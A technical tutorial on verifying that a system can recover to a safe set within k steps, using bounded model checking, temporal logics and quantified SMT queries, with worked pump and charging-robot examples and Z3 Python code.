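# Checking that a system can recover within k steps, using bounded model checking and quantified SMT

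## What it means to be recoverable within k steps

In formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to answer questions about a system, a system is recoverable if it can still get back to a safe condition from wherever it ends up, however many steps that takes. It is recoverable within k steps if it can always get back in at most k steps, where k is a fixed number. Engineers often check this bounded claim instead of the unbounded one because they can write it as a single logical formula to give to a program called a solver.

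### States, steps and the safe set

A transition system is a set of states, one or more of them initial, and a relation that specifies which states can follow each state in one step. A state is a complete description of the system at one moment, such as the value of every variable in a program, or the mode, temperature and speed of a machine. A run is a sequence of states in which every step obeys the relation, and a state is reachable if some run from an initial state arrives at it.

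An example pump has four states: Normal, Hot, Cooling and Seized. It starts in Normal, where it can stay or go to Hot. From Hot it can stay or go to Cooling, and from Cooling it goes back to Normal. Seized leads only to itself, and for now no other state leads to it, so it is unreachable and doesn't affect any claim about the states the pump can reach. The safe set S contains the states that count as recovered, here only Normal.

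Whether a state is reachable depends on the whole transition relation, and changing a single transition can make the difference. *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) describes two processes that share a resource, each either waiting or using it, which gives four states. The state in which both use the resource is unreachable at first, but adding one faulty transition makes it reachable in two steps. A person can check four states by eye, but a counter with b bits has 2^b states, and real hardware and software grow in the same way. This is why so much of the field consists of ways to avoid listing states one by one.

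### Never leaving, always returning, being able to return

People who want a system to be safe may have any of three claims in mind, and computation tree logic (CTL) distinguishes them. CTL is a branching-time logic, which means it treats the future as a tree of possible runs. Its operators are written as pairs of letters. A means "on all runs from here" and E means "on some run from here". G means "at every state along the run" and F means "at some state along the run".

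AG S means that the system never leaves S. AG AF S means that every run returns to S, however often it leaves. Recoverability is AG EF S, which means that from every reachable state, some continuation reaches S. If every state has at least one successor, as model checkers usually assume, then AG S implies AG AF S, which in turn implies AG EF S. The converses do not hold, as small changes to the pump show.

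| Claim | Pump as described | Pump that cannot stay in Hot | Pump with an added step from Hot to Seized |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG S: never leaves S | false | false | false |
| AG AF S: every run returns to S | false | true | false |
| AG EF S: some continuation reaches S | true | true | false |

The pump fails AG AF S because it can go to Hot and stay there forever. It is still recoverable because it can move to Cooling at any point while it is in Hot. AG EF S requires only that a return to S always remain possible, so a system can satisfy it without ever returning. The notation also doesn't specify whether an operator, a controller or chance picks the continuation, which matters a good deal.

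The claims also differ in what it takes to refute them. A finite run that reaches a state outside S refutes AG S. An infinite run that stays outside S refutes the claim that every run reaches S. In a finite system, such a run can have the shape of a lasso, which TU Graz's lecture slides *SAT-Based Model Checking* describe as a stem followed by a loop that repeats forever. No single run is enough to refute AG EF S. A pump that stays in Hot forever and a pump that stays in Seized forever both trace a lasso outside S, but only Seized refutes recoverability. Showing this requires checking every continuation from Seized and finding that none leads back to S. This requirement causes most of the technical difficulty in checking recoverability.

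### Putting a number on the way back

A state is k-step recoverable if it can reach S in at most k steps. The bounded claim is that every reachable bad state is k-step recoverable. A bad state is one from which recovery is required, and for the pump we count every state outside S as bad. Cooling is one step from Normal and Hot is two, so the claim holds for k = 2, and 2 is the minimal recovery bound, k_min. With k = 1 the check fails on Hot, even though nothing is wrong with the pump.

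When every state outside S counts as bad, the bounded claim implies the unbounded one, because a system that can always get back within k steps can always get back. A failed bounded check leaves open whether the system is recoverable, because the way back may be longer than k. If a finite system is recoverable, some k is large enough, since a shortest route back never visits the same state twice. An infinite system may have no such k. For example, a queue that can grow to any length but shrink by only one item per step can always clear its backlog, but the number of steps this takes has no upper bound.

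The usual reason for replacing "some continuation reaches S" with "some continuation reaches S within k steps" is practical. The first claim unfolds into an endless list of alternatives: the system is in S now, or it can be there after one step, or after two, and so on. Fixing k ends the list at k steps, leaving a finite formula.

The other reason for the bound, which has nothing to do with solvers, is that a recovery that takes too long may be no use. If the pump feeds a boiler that runs dry after ten minutes, and one step of the model stands for one minute, then a return to Normal after forty steps comes too late. Here the boiler's time limit determines k, and the bounded claim is the one the engineer should want. Choosing k because the solver could handle it is much harder to justify, so anyone reading a result should be able to find out how k was chosen.

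### From a run to a formula

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver is a program that decides whether some choice of values makes a formula true. *Model Checking for Rectangular Hybrid Systems* (Nguyen, Haddad and Johnson, 2022) presents SMT as an extension of Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which every variable is either true or false. An SMT solver also accepts statements from background theories, such as inequalities between real numbers or operations on bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits. For the conditions x > 2y, y > 3 and x < 6, it returns "unsatisfiable", because the first two force x above 6. If the last condition is relaxed to x < 8, it returns "satisfiable" and supplies values that work, such as y = 3.5 and x = 7.5. This is convenient for a pump whose state includes a temperature, because the engineer can write the physics as inequalities without converting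 them to Boolean form.

Bounded model checking turns a question about runs into a formula of this kind. The engineer writes one copy of the state variables for each moment of the run, s₀, s₁ and so on up to sₙ, and one copy of the transition relation T for each step between them. This is called unrolling. The formula also requires that the run begin in an initial state and contain a violation V of the property under test.

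Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₙ₋₁, sₙ) ∧ (V(s₀) ∨ V(s₁) ∨ … ∨ V(sₙ))

The symbol ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". The number n is the search depth, the maximum number of steps from the start that the check searches for a counterexample. Most of the literature calls this number k, but here k is the recovery bound, and a recovery check needs both. The formula is satisfiable exactly when a counterexample of length at most n exists, according to a theorem in the TU Graz slides.

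For the pump that can seize, V picks out the state Seized. At depth 0 the pump can only be in Normal, so the formula is unsatisfiable. At depth 1 it can be in Normal or Hot, and the formula is still unsatisfiable. At depth 2 the solver returns Normal, Hot, Seized, which an engineer can read as the sequence of states that leads to the failure. *Bounded Model Checking* (Tripakis, 2019) describes this procedure as a loop over growing lengths, and notes that finishing the loop without a hit shows only that no run of up to n steps reaches the violation, since longer runs remain unexamined. Every finite system has a completeness threshold, a depth beyond which nothing new can be found, but it is often far too large to use.

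Bounded model checking dates from 1999. Early model checkers listed reachable states explicitly and could manage a few million of them. Their successors used binary decision diagrams, compact graphs that represent sets of states, and could handle 10^20 states or more before running out of memory. In *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues proposed replacing the diagrams with a SAT solver that checks the unrolled formula. Their first example is a three-bit shift register that should contain only zeros after three shifts, but a design error feeds in ones. They unrolled the transition relation twice, required the last state to lead back to one of the three states on the run, and required every state to be non-zero. A register that holds three ones forever satisfies all of these constraints, so two steps of unrolling are enough to reveal the error.

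According to the 2003 survey by Biere and colleagues, most of the relevant companies had adopted bounded model checking within three years, using it alongside the older tools. The survey also reports that it did better than decision diagrams when the search depth was small, typically no more than 60 to 80 steps, but that in most realistic cases it could not prove the absence of errors. Solvers have since improved a great deal, so those depths are of historical interest. However, each further step still adds another copy of the transition relation, and Nguyen and colleagues continue to name memory as the obstacle for long runs.

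Recoverability does not fit this formula as it stands, because all the variables are implicitly under a "there exists" and the solver looks for any one run with a violation. k-step recovery fails when there exists a run to some state from which every continuation of up to k steps stays outside S. This puts a "for all" inside the "there exists", which logicians call quantifier alternation, and makes the formula much harder to solve. Bounded model checking has had this limit from the beginning. The 1999 paper by Biere and colleagues deals with properties of single runs and notes that the technique extends to formulas whose path quantifiers are all A or all E, but AG EF S has one of each.

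### A candidate specification for AI systems

Some AI safety researchers want proofs like this for AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing alone can never rule out a serious failure. They propose that a safety guarantee should rest on three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that describes the acceptable effects, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The framework doesn't prescribe a particular specification, and it allows properties in temporal logic. Recoverability is a natural candidate because a system acting in a messy environment will eventually leave any safe set S that is narrow enough to be useful. It is therefore often impossible to guarantee that the system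 never leaves S, but it may be possible to prove that it can still return, which keeps mistakes correctable. The paper gives a similar example of a self-driving car with monitors that check at run time whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system that maintains a smaller core specification when they do not.

A calculation in the same paper supports keeping recoveries short, because a proof about a longer plan depends more on the model being right. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved to meet its specification over n steps of the model meets it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a fixed recovery plan of k steps, the corresponding lower bound is (1 − ε)^k. When ε is one in a thousand, this bound is about 98 per cent for a plan of 20 steps and about 37 per cent for a plan of 1,000 steps.

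The best-funded attempt to build such a system has since changed its plans. Safeguarded AI is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder, and Dalrymple was its first director. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that general-purpose AI models had improved faster than the plan assumed, so it no longer made sense to pay a dedicated team to develop specialised ones. ARIA stopped that part of the programme. His successor, Ammann, reports in the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million moved from machine learning to mathematical tools. Ammann also judges it less likely that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper", as the programme originally hoped. The programme now prioritises cybersecurity, and ARIA's *Safeguarded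 AI* page confirms that a planned second round of cyber-physical applications, where software controls physical equipment, will not go ahead. Ammann still lists such systems as a later aim, including one that combines a main controller, a monitor and a backup, with a proof about their combined behaviour. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Proofs now take much less work to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. Writing down the right property has not become as easy. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying AI agents' plans, identifies specification as a bottleneck. It reports that automatic translation from ordinary language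 into logic usually yields well-formed formulas, but much less often formulas that mean what the writer intended, and that a proof of the wrong formula gives false assurance.

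## Stating the property: from which states, by whose choice, and for how long

The phrase "can recover within k steps" leaves open which states the system must be able to recover from, who chooses the steps, and how long the system must stay in S once it gets there. It also leaves open whether the system must avoid certain states on the way, and whether a second fault can occur before it has recovered from the first. Each of these choices changes the formula, and a system can satisfy one version but violate another.

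### Every error state, or only what a disturbance has just produced

The most general statement of the property comes from Özkan and Würdemann (2021), in *Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems*. They take any transition system and two conditions, SAFE and BAD, which do not have to be opposites. SAFE describes the safe set S and BAD describes the bad states. In their explicit resilience problem someone supplies k, and the question is whether every reachable bad state is k-step recoverable:

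∀s′ [ reachable(s′) ∧ BAD(s′) → ∃s″ ( steps(s′, s″) ≤ k ∧ SAFE(s″) ) ]

Here steps(s′, s″) is the length of the shortest path from s′ to s″. If every state has a successor, the same property in CTL is

AG ( BAD → SAFE ∨ EX SAFE ∨ EX EX SAFE ∨ … )

with at most k copies of EX in a row, where EX means "in some next state". In the bounded resilience problem nobody supplies k, and the question is whether any k will do:

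∃k ∀s′ [ reachable(s′) ∧ BAD(s′) → ∃s″ ( steps(s′, s″) ≤ k ∧ SAFE(s″) ) ]

The position of "∃k" matters because the same k has to work for every bad state. The queue with an unlimited backlog has no such k, so it fails the bounded problem even though it satisfies AG (BAD → EF SAFE).

Both problems are undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can answer either one correctly for every system. If SAFE is false everywhere, no state can recover, so the property holds exactly when the system never reaches a bad state. An algorithm for resilience would therefore also decide reachability, which is undecidable for infinite systems in general. Both problems are decidable for finite systems, because a program can in principle visit every state. Özkan and Würdemann also prove them decidable for one class of infinite systems, with an algorithm that computes k_min.

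The harder decision for an engineer is what to put in BAD. It can contain every state outside S, which Özkan and Würdemann call the error states, or only the states that a disturbance has just produced. Their example of the second option is a supply chain with a production site, a warehouse and two shops. S requires at least one product in the warehouse and in each shop, and the disturbances are purchases and warehouse accidents. For this option, the model has to record whether the system or the environment took the last step, so they add a marker to the state that each system step sets to "s" and each environment step sets to "e". BAD is then the set of states whose marker is "e". A plan they describe by hand restores the stock in 17 steps, and their algorithm finds that k_min is 6.

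A system that can recover from every error state can also recover from every disturbance, but the converse is false. For example, in the pump with the added step from Hot to Seized, we can assume that a blocked inlet moves the pump from Normal to Hot and that every other step is the pump's own.

- BAD = "the inlet has just blocked": the pump passes with k = 2, by way of Cooling.
- BAD = "outside S": the pump fails for every k, because it can reach Seized and never leave.

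Özkan and Würdemann give a similar counterexample. Their system can return to S in one step after any disturbance, but if it applies the wrong rule instead, it enters an error state from which it can't return. The two versions agree when the system can get from every reachable error state to a freshly disturbed one, because it can recover from there. The two values of k_min then differ by at most the worst-case number of steps needed to reach a freshly disturbed state.

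The disturbance version is reasonable for testing a design against a list of events. But it leaves out wrong steps that the system itself takes, and passing it does not establish AG EF S. Relying on it assumes that the system will not take such a step, so it matters who chooses the steps.

### Who chooses the steps

Like AG EF S, these formulas do not specify who chooses the path. In the supply chain, the transition relation covers the moves of both sides, so the existential quantifier ranges over the customers' purchases as well as the firm's deliveries. The stock can return within six steps if both sides' moves are favourable. If the customers are unhelpful, the firm may need longer or may be unable to restore the stock.

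"Can recover" has three common meanings. To separate them, we write each step as sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, uᵢ, dᵢ), where uᵢ is the system's action and dᵢ is whatever its surroundings do. The table applies each meaning to two pumps with k = 2. The first pump's controller waits in Hot for the temperature to drop by itself. The second pump's controller always starts cooling, but warm inlet water can push the pump from Cooling back to Hot.

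| Reading | After a bad state s₀ | Controller that waits | Controller that cools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some path exists | ∃u₀ ∃d₀ ∃u₁ ∃d₁ | passes | passes |
| The controller takes it, if nothing interferes | uᵢ = C(sᵢ), no disturbance | fails | passes |
| The controller gets back whatever happens | uᵢ = C(sᵢ), ∀d₀ ∀d₁ | fails | fails |

Only the last row supports a claim such as "the pump will recover". The first row shows that recovery is physically possible. If recovery is impossible, no controller can help, and the designer has to change the pump.

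Fixing the recovery controller C also simplifies the formula, because it removes "there exists" from the steps after s₀ and leaves only a "for all" over disturbances. A violation is then a single run that reaches a bad state and spends the next k steps outside S, which ordinary bounded model checking can search for. However, the result applies only to C. The pump with the waiting controller fails the check, although it would pass with a better rule.

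If nobody has designed the controller yet, the claim is that one exists, and the quantifiers alternate, as in ∃u₀ ∀d₀ ∃u₁ ∀d₁, and so on for k rounds. Each action may depend on the disturbances so far. The order ∃u₀ ∃u₁ ∀d₀ ∀d₁ expresses the stronger claim that a plan fixed in advance works for every disturbance. Suppose a gust moves a cart one metre to the left or right of its mark, and the controller can then push it one metre either way. A controller that can observe where the cart went can always return it, but no push chosen beforehand works for both gusts. The claim therefore has to specify what the controller can observe.

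*Resilience of Timed Systems* studies the two extremes for timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks. A system is existentially resilient if, after a timing fault such as a missed deadline, some continuation returns to normal behaviour, and universally resilient if every continuation does. An algorithm can decide the existential version using memory at most exponential in the size of the system, while the universal version is undecidable for timed automata in general. A fixed controller still simplifies the check when recovery means reaching a state in S. In this paper, recovery means rejoining some behaviour of the fault-free system, and testing that on every run is much harder than testing whether a state lies in S.

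### Touching the safe set or staying there

All the formulas so far accept a system that enters S for one step and falls out again. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, add a requirement on how long the recovery lasts. They use signal temporal logic (STL), a language for properties of measured quantities over time. For a condition φ, such as "the temperature is below 80 degrees", they define

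R(φ) = ¬φ U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

where U means "until" and G means "always", each within the stated time interval. φ may be false for at most α time units, and once it becomes true it has to stay true for β units. α plays the part of the recovery bound k. β is the new requirement, which Chen and colleagues call durability.

They score a signal with two numbers. If recovery takes t_rec and then lasts t_dur, the score is the pair (α − t_rec, t_dur − β). A positive number is a margin and a negative number is a shortfall. In one of their examples, the condition is x > 0, with α = 1 and β = 2. The condition is false at times 0 and 1, true from 2 to 5, and false again at 6. From time 0, recovery takes 2 units and lasts 4, so the pair is (1 − 2, 4 − 2) = (−1, 2). The signal recovers one unit late and then holds two units longer than required. Later in the same signal, the condition is false at 13, 14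 and 15 and true from 16 to 20. From time 13, recovery takes 3 units and lasts 5, which gives (−2, 3).

The second recovery is slower than the first but lasts longer, so neither is better overall, and Chen and colleagues keep both pairs instead of merging them into one score. But they rank any pair with two positive numbers above any pair with a negative number, so a long stay in S can't make up for a missed deadline.

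The simpler formula F[0,α] G[0,β) φ accepts some signals that R(φ) rejects. F means "at some time within the interval", so the formula accepts any lasting recovery that starts by time α, while R(φ) tests only the first recovery. For example, let α = 3 and β = 2, and take a signal that is bad, good, bad, good, good at times 0 to 4. The signal satisfies the simpler formula because the recovery that starts at time 3 lasts two steps, but it violates R(φ) because the first recovery lasts only one.

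The formula G R(φ), which applies R(φ) at every moment, is stricter than Chen and colleagues' description of it as enforcing the requirement for each recovery in the interval. At time 5 in their example, φ is true, so recovery takes no time, but φ becomes false one unit later and the pair is (1, −1). The same thing happens whenever φ is about to become false, so for β of 2 or more, G R(φ) rejects any signal that drops out of φ during the interval, however quickly it recovers. The end of a recording causes a similar problem. Their simulated delivery drone stays below its height limit for its whole 130-second flight and still scores (4, −4), because no time remains at the final instant to show durability. Requiring R(φ) only where φ is false, as in G (¬φ → R(φ)), removes the first problem and matches the pattern AG (BAD → …).

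An STL formula describes one signal at a time, so a claim about a whole system still has to specify which runs it covers. In a transition system, durability means replacing S with a smaller target, the set of states from which the system stays in S for β steps, counting the present one. The property must also specify whether staying only has to be possible or has to happen on every run. The original pump can remain in Normal indefinitely, so it passes for every β if staying only has to be possible. If every run has to stay, it fails with β = 2, because it can go from Normal to Hot in the next step. An engineer who wants the pump to remain in S for good needs a target that is an invariant set, which the system never leaves under its controller.

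### What the system must avoid on the way

A recovery can do more damage than the fault. To rule this out, the claim lists forbidden states and asks for a path that misses them:

∃s₁ … ∃sⱼ with j ≤ k: each step obeys T, sⱼ is in S, and none of s₀, …, sⱼ is forbidden

Suppose the pump can leave Hot only through a new state, Venting, which releases steam into a room where people work and then leads back to Normal. The pump passes with k = 2 if no states are forbidden, but fails for every k if Venting is forbidden. The engineer will tolerate the bad state Hot for a few minutes but won't tolerate Venting for even one step, so bad states and forbidden states have to be listed separately.

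Avoiding forbidden states on the planned path may not be enough if something can divert the system from it. In *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks*, Oliveira, Tavakkoli Anbarani and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who switches on machine actions that the control software has switched off. After such an attack, the system must reach a region where the attacker has nothing left to exploit. No state on the path may be unsafe or open to another attack, and no sequence of uncontrollable events may lead from the path to such a state. If an uncontrollable event diverts the system, the state it reaches must have its own path to the region that meets the same conditions.

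One test of the definition uses a model factory that sorts red and blue parts with two pneumatic pushers. If the attacker controls only one pusher, every misdirected part can be recovered in an acceptable way, for example through manual sorting. If the attacker controls both, the system fails the test. When a red part reaches the first position and the attacker fires the second pusher, the only way back uses the first pusher, which the attacker also controls. The machinery could still make that move, so the system would have passed a check without forbidden states.

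Oliveira and colleagues' definition requires recovery only from the states in which the system has just detected an attack, and it sets no limit on the number of steps. They also assume that the system detects every attack immediately. In a real plant, a k counted from detection leaves out the time that detection took.

A check can enforce only the prohibitions that someone has written down. If the definitions of S and the forbidden states both leave out wear on the pump's bearings, every recovery can add to that wear and still pass the check.

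### When faults come again

A bound on one recovery doesn't cover a second fault that arrives halfway through it. *Rapid Recovery for Systems with Scarce Faults* (Huang, Schewe and colleagues, 2012) defines "k-resilience" for this case, where k is a number of faults, not steps. This report calls that number f to avoid confusion. A system is f-resilient if it can survive an endless series of groups of up to f faults in close succession, recovering fully after each group, provided it has enough time between groups.

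The definition is a game between a controller and an opponent. The controller proposes a recovery step, and the opponent either allows it or substitutes a fault. Until the first fault, the controller must keep the system inside a good region. After that fault, it must bring the system back to the region while the opponent plays at most f faults in total. The f-resilient states are the largest set from which the controller can win when the set itself is the good region, so every successful recovery ends in a state that can withstand the next f faults.

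Their four-state example shows why that last condition is there. States 1, 2 and 3 work, and state 4 is a fatal error. A fault moves the system one state towards 4, and a recovery step moves it one state back towards 1. If the good region contained all three working states, state 2 would seem able to withstand two faults, because the first fault leads to state 3, which is still in the region, so the game ends. But a second fault immediately afterwards would lead to state 4. Only state 1 is 2-resilient. A safe set defined only as "nothing fatal has happened yet" is therefore too wide for a system that has to recover repeatedly.

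Redundant computers raise the same issue. Five processors that vote on every result still give correct answers after two fail, so they tolerate two faults. But if nobody repairs the failed processors, the group never returns to a state in which it can tolerate two more faults, so it is not 2-resilient.

How much this matters depends on how quickly repairs happen. Huang and colleagues consider a 20-hour flight with one fault every 10 hours on average and a repair time of 36 seconds. A design that survives only one fault in total fails on 59.4 per cent of flights. A design that recovers after each fault fails only if a second fault occurs during the 36-second repair, which happens on about 0.2 per cent of flights. For designs that survive three faults in total or three at a time, the failure rates are 14.3 per cent and 0.0000002 per cent respectively. These figures assume that faults occur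 randomly and independently, which is not true if a power surge damages several units at once or an attacker waits for the repair to begin.

f and the recovery bound k answer different questions, and a claim can use both. If the system needs at most k undisturbed steps to recover from a single fault, two faults further apart than that count as separate groups. A short k therefore makes it less likely that faults pile up.

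Ban Kirigin, Comer and colleagues (2024), in *Technical Report*, limit both the number of disruptions and the time. In their (n, a, b)-resilience, n is the number of disruptions and is unrelated to search depth. The system must reach its goal within a + b time units without entering a critical state, and disruptions can occur only during the first a. Their running example is a researcher who has to fly from Frankfurt to Dubrovnik in time for a conference's main event, despite delayed flights and schedule changes. Formally, there exists a plan such that, for every first disruption, there exists a new plan, and so on. Each disruption adds another "for all, there exists" pair, which moves the problem to a harder complexity class.

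Ban Kirigin and colleagues call b the recovery time, but a recovery can take longer than b and still satisfy the property. After a disruption at time d, the system has a − d + b time units left, which equals b only if the disruption comes at the last permitted moment. A traveller whose first flight is late on Monday morning may therefore take until Wednesday to get back on track. Limiting every recovery to b requires a separate condition.

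Time-bounded recovery has another meaning for shields, which are components that monitor a system's outputs and replace any that would break a safety rule. In *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), Bloem, Jensen and colleagues build shields for systems with real-time deadlines. Once the system makes an error, the shield takes over and keeps the outputs correct, so the safety rule holds throughout. Recovery here means that the system regains control of its outputs. Guaranteed recovery means that the shield stops interfering after some finite time, which may differ from run to run. Guaranteed time-bounded recovery requires it to stop within T time units of the error on every run.

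Handing control back to the system is difficult because the shield can observe the system's outputs but not its internal state. It therefore tracks several fault models, each describing a possible fault, such as a jump to the wrong location or a clock reset at the wrong time. It discards a model when the outputs contradict it, and it returns control once all the remaining models put the system in the same state as the shield. Sometimes no such shield exists. If a fault changes a clock that the system never resets, the states of the shield and the system can never match again.

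The guarantee covers a single transient fault, with correct behaviour before and after it, and only if one of the fault models includes that fault. Covering every fault of a given type can take exponentially many models. The guarantee does not cover a second fault during recovery, which the definition of Huang and colleagues is designed to handle. Bloem and colleagues tested shields on simulated platoons of cars, but those shields were the basic kind without a recovery guarantee.

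### Writing the claim down

Calling a system "resilient" leaves all of these choices open, and some authors use the word for a different property. Zhang (2026), in *Resilience in labeled real-time automata*, counts a system as resilient only if it returns to normal after enough events and an outside observer cannot tell that the fault occurred. The second condition makes sense for a system that must keep secrets, but a maintenance engineer usually wants faults to be visible.

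For the pump, a claim with the gaps filled in could read as follows. Whenever the inlet has just blocked, controller C brings the pump back to Normal within five one-minute steps and keeps it there for at least ten, counting the step on which it arrives. It does so for any inlet temperature between 5 and 30 degrees, without passing through Venting or Seized, provided that the inlet does not block again in the meantime. With sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, C(sᵢ), dᵢ), the general form is:

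∀ reachable bad s₀, ∀ permitted d₀, d₁, …, ∃j ≤ k: the β states from sⱼ onwards are all in S, and no state from s₀ to the last of them is forbidden

A written claim should state:

- what one step of the model stands for, and what the state includes
- the safe set, the bad states and the forbidden states, each as a formula
- whether the claim covers every reachable bad state or only those within a search depth n
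- k, in steps and in real time, and whether the count starts at the fault or at its detection
- whether a path merely exists or a named controller takes it, and what that controller can observe
- which disturbances may act during recovery, and within what limits
- how long the system has to stay in S, and whether it will stay or merely could
- how many faults the claim allows, of what kinds, and how close together

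## Writing the check as a quantified formula

The example in this section is a robot that must return to its charging dock. Its state is a pair (x, b), where x is its distance from the dock in metres and b is its battery charge. It starts with x = 0 and b = 20. Each step moves it one metre away from the dock or one metre back and uses one unit of charge, and arriving at the dock refills the battery to 20. The robot moves outward only if b is at least x + 2, and it cannot move on an empty battery. The safe set S contains the states with x = 0, and all other states are bad.

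The robot moves outward only when b ≥ x + 2, which leaves enough charge for the way home, so b never falls below x. An outward step from (x, b) leads to (x + 1, b − 1), where b − 1 is at least x + 1. An inward step lowers both numbers by one, and arriving at the dock resets b to 20. The sum x + b never exceeds 20, because an outward step leaves it unchanged, an inward step lowers it by two, and arrival resets it to 20. So 2x ≤ x + b ≤ 20, and the robot never gets further than x = 10. If it drives straight out, it arrives there with b = 10 and can then only turn round. The way back from x takes x steps, so k_min is 10.

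### The claim and its negation

Take a run s₀, …, sᵢ that ends in a bad state, and write t₁, …, tₖ for the states of a possible recovery, with t₀ = sᵢ. The recovery works if it reaches S after some number of steps between 0 and k:

R = S(t₀) ∨ [T(t₀, t₁) ∧ S(t₁)] ∨ … ∨ [T(t₀, t₁) ∧ … ∧ T(tₖ₋₁, tₖ) ∧ S(tₖ)]

A recovery that arrives early satisfies one of the shorter alternatives, and the remaining t's can then take any values. The claim for runs of i steps is

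∀s₀ … sᵢ [ Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) ∧ Bad(sᵢ) → ∃t₁ … tₖ R ]

and the whole check consists of this claim for every i from 0 to the search depth n.

The engineer gives the solver the negation, so that it looks for a failure. Negation turns "for all" into "there exists" and the other way round, and it turns "if A then B" into "A and not B":

∃s₀ … sᵢ [ Init(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ) ∧ Bad(sᵢ) ∧ ∀t₁ … tₖ ¬R ]

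Hsu, Sánchez and Bonakdarpour (2020), in *Bounded Model Checking for Hyperproperties*, build queries of the same shape and give a rule for placing the transition relation. It is joined to the rest of the formula with "and" under "there exists", and becomes the condition of an "if … then" under "for all". The "for all" case is easy to get wrong. If the inner part is written as "for all t₁ … tₖ, the steps obey T and stay outside S", it is false, because many values of the t's do not obey T. The query is then unsatisfiable for every system, so every system passes the check.

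Here is the query for the robot in the Python interface of Z3, a widely used SMT solver. Z3 treats free variables as existentially quantified, so we only have to write out the "for all".

```python
from z3 import *

def step(x, b, x2, b2):                       # T: one move of the robot
    out  = And(b >= x + 2, x2 == x + 1, b2 == b - 1)
    back = And(x >= 1, b >= 1, x2 == x - 1,
               b2 == If(x2 == 0, 20, b - 1))
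    return Or(out, back)

def steps(x, b, j):                           # the first j moves obey T
    return [step(x[m], b[m], x[m+1], b[m+1]) for m in range(j)]

def query(i, k):                              # i moves out, k moves to recover
    x, b = IntVector('x', i + 1), IntVector('b', i + 1)
    y, c = IntVector('y', k), IntVector('c', k)
    ys, cs = [x[i]] + y, [b[i]] + c           # recovery starts where the run ends
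    R = Or([And(steps(ys, cs, j) + [ys[j] == 0]) for j in range(k + 1)])
    s = Solver()
    s.add(x[0] == 0, b[0] == 20, x[i] != 0)   # start at the dock, end away from it
    s.add(steps(x, b, i))
    s.add(ForAll(y + c, Not(R)))              # no recovery within k moves
    return s.check()
```

With k = 8, the query is unsatisfiable for every i from 0 to 8. At i = 9, the run that goes straight out to x = 9 and has 11 units of charge left satisfies it.

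### Reading the answer

"Satisfiable" means that some run reaches a bad state from which no path of up to k steps leads back to S. The solver supplies this run, and the engineer can replay it in a simulator, but no single run can show that recovery is impossible. Repeating the query with a larger k is a quick way to learn more. For i = 9 and k = 9, the query is unsatisfiable, so the robot at x = 9 can recover but needs more steps than the smaller k allowed.

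Replaying a trace in a simulator does not prove the encoding correct, even when the results agree, since the checker and the simulator may share the same modelling mistake. pyfcstm's *BMC solving, witnesses, and replay boundaries* gives this warning about its checker, which uses Z3 to find traces of state-machine models and reruns them in a simulator.

"Unsatisfiable" means that every bad state at the end of a run of i steps is k-step recoverable. The check passes if all the queries from i = 0 to n are unsatisfiable. But a query is also unsatisfiable when no run reaches a bad state. If someone mistypes the rule for outward moves as b ≥ x + 22, the robot never leaves its dock and the check passes for every k. Deleting the "for all" line exposes the mistake, because the remaining formula should be satisfiable for every i from 1 upwards, but here it never is. pyfcstm automates this test. After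 an unsatisfiable result, it drops the property and checks whether the rest of the formula is satisfiable.

"Unknown" means that the solver could not decide the query or ran out of time, so it is not evidence either way. If any of the n + 1 queries returns "unknown", the whole check is undecided, unless another query is satisfiable, in which case the check fails. The inner "for all" makes "unknown" much more likely than in ordinary bounded model checking because of how solvers handle quantifiers.

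Whether "satisfiable" is a good result depends on whether the query describes a goal or a failure. If an engineer asks for a run that reaches some desired state, "satisfiable" means success. A report of the result should therefore include which of the two the query described, along with the solver's answer.

### Three ways to choose the states that must recover

Unrolling n steps is only one way to fill the outer part of the formula, the part that picks out the bad states. An engineer can replace the whole run s₀, …, sᵢ by a single state s and a condition Inv(s) that every reachable state satisfies:

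∃s [ Inv(s) ∧ Bad(s) ∧ ∀t₁ … tₖ ¬R ]

Such a condition is an invariant, and two small queries without a "for all" are enough to prove it. The first checks whether some initial state violates Inv, and the second whether some step starts in Inv and ends outside it. If both are unsatisfiable, no run of any length leaves Inv. The argument that b never falls below x was a hand proof of this kind.

The invariant has to be tight enough to exclude unreachable states from which recovery would take too long. For the robot, 0 ≤ x ≤ b ≤ 20 is a correct invariant, but it allows the state x = 20, b = 20. The robot can never reach that state and would need 20 steps to recover from it. Adding x + b ≤ 20 removes it and every other state with x > 10.

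The crudest choice is to leave out Inv and require recovery from every state the variables can express. These states include x = 1 with b = 0, where the robot is stranded one metre from its dock, so the check fails for every k. This requirement is right if a fault such as corrupted memory could put the system into any state, but otherwise it mostly produces false alarms.

| States in the outer part | Smallest k that passes | What a pass covers | What a failure means |
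|---|---|---|---|
| Ends of runs of at most 8 steps | 8 | bad states within 8 steps of the start | a reachable state needs more than k steps |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ b ≤ 20 | 20 | every reachable bad state | some state needs more than k steps, but it may be unreachable |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ b ≤ 20 and x + b ≤ 20 | 10 | every reachable bad state | as above |
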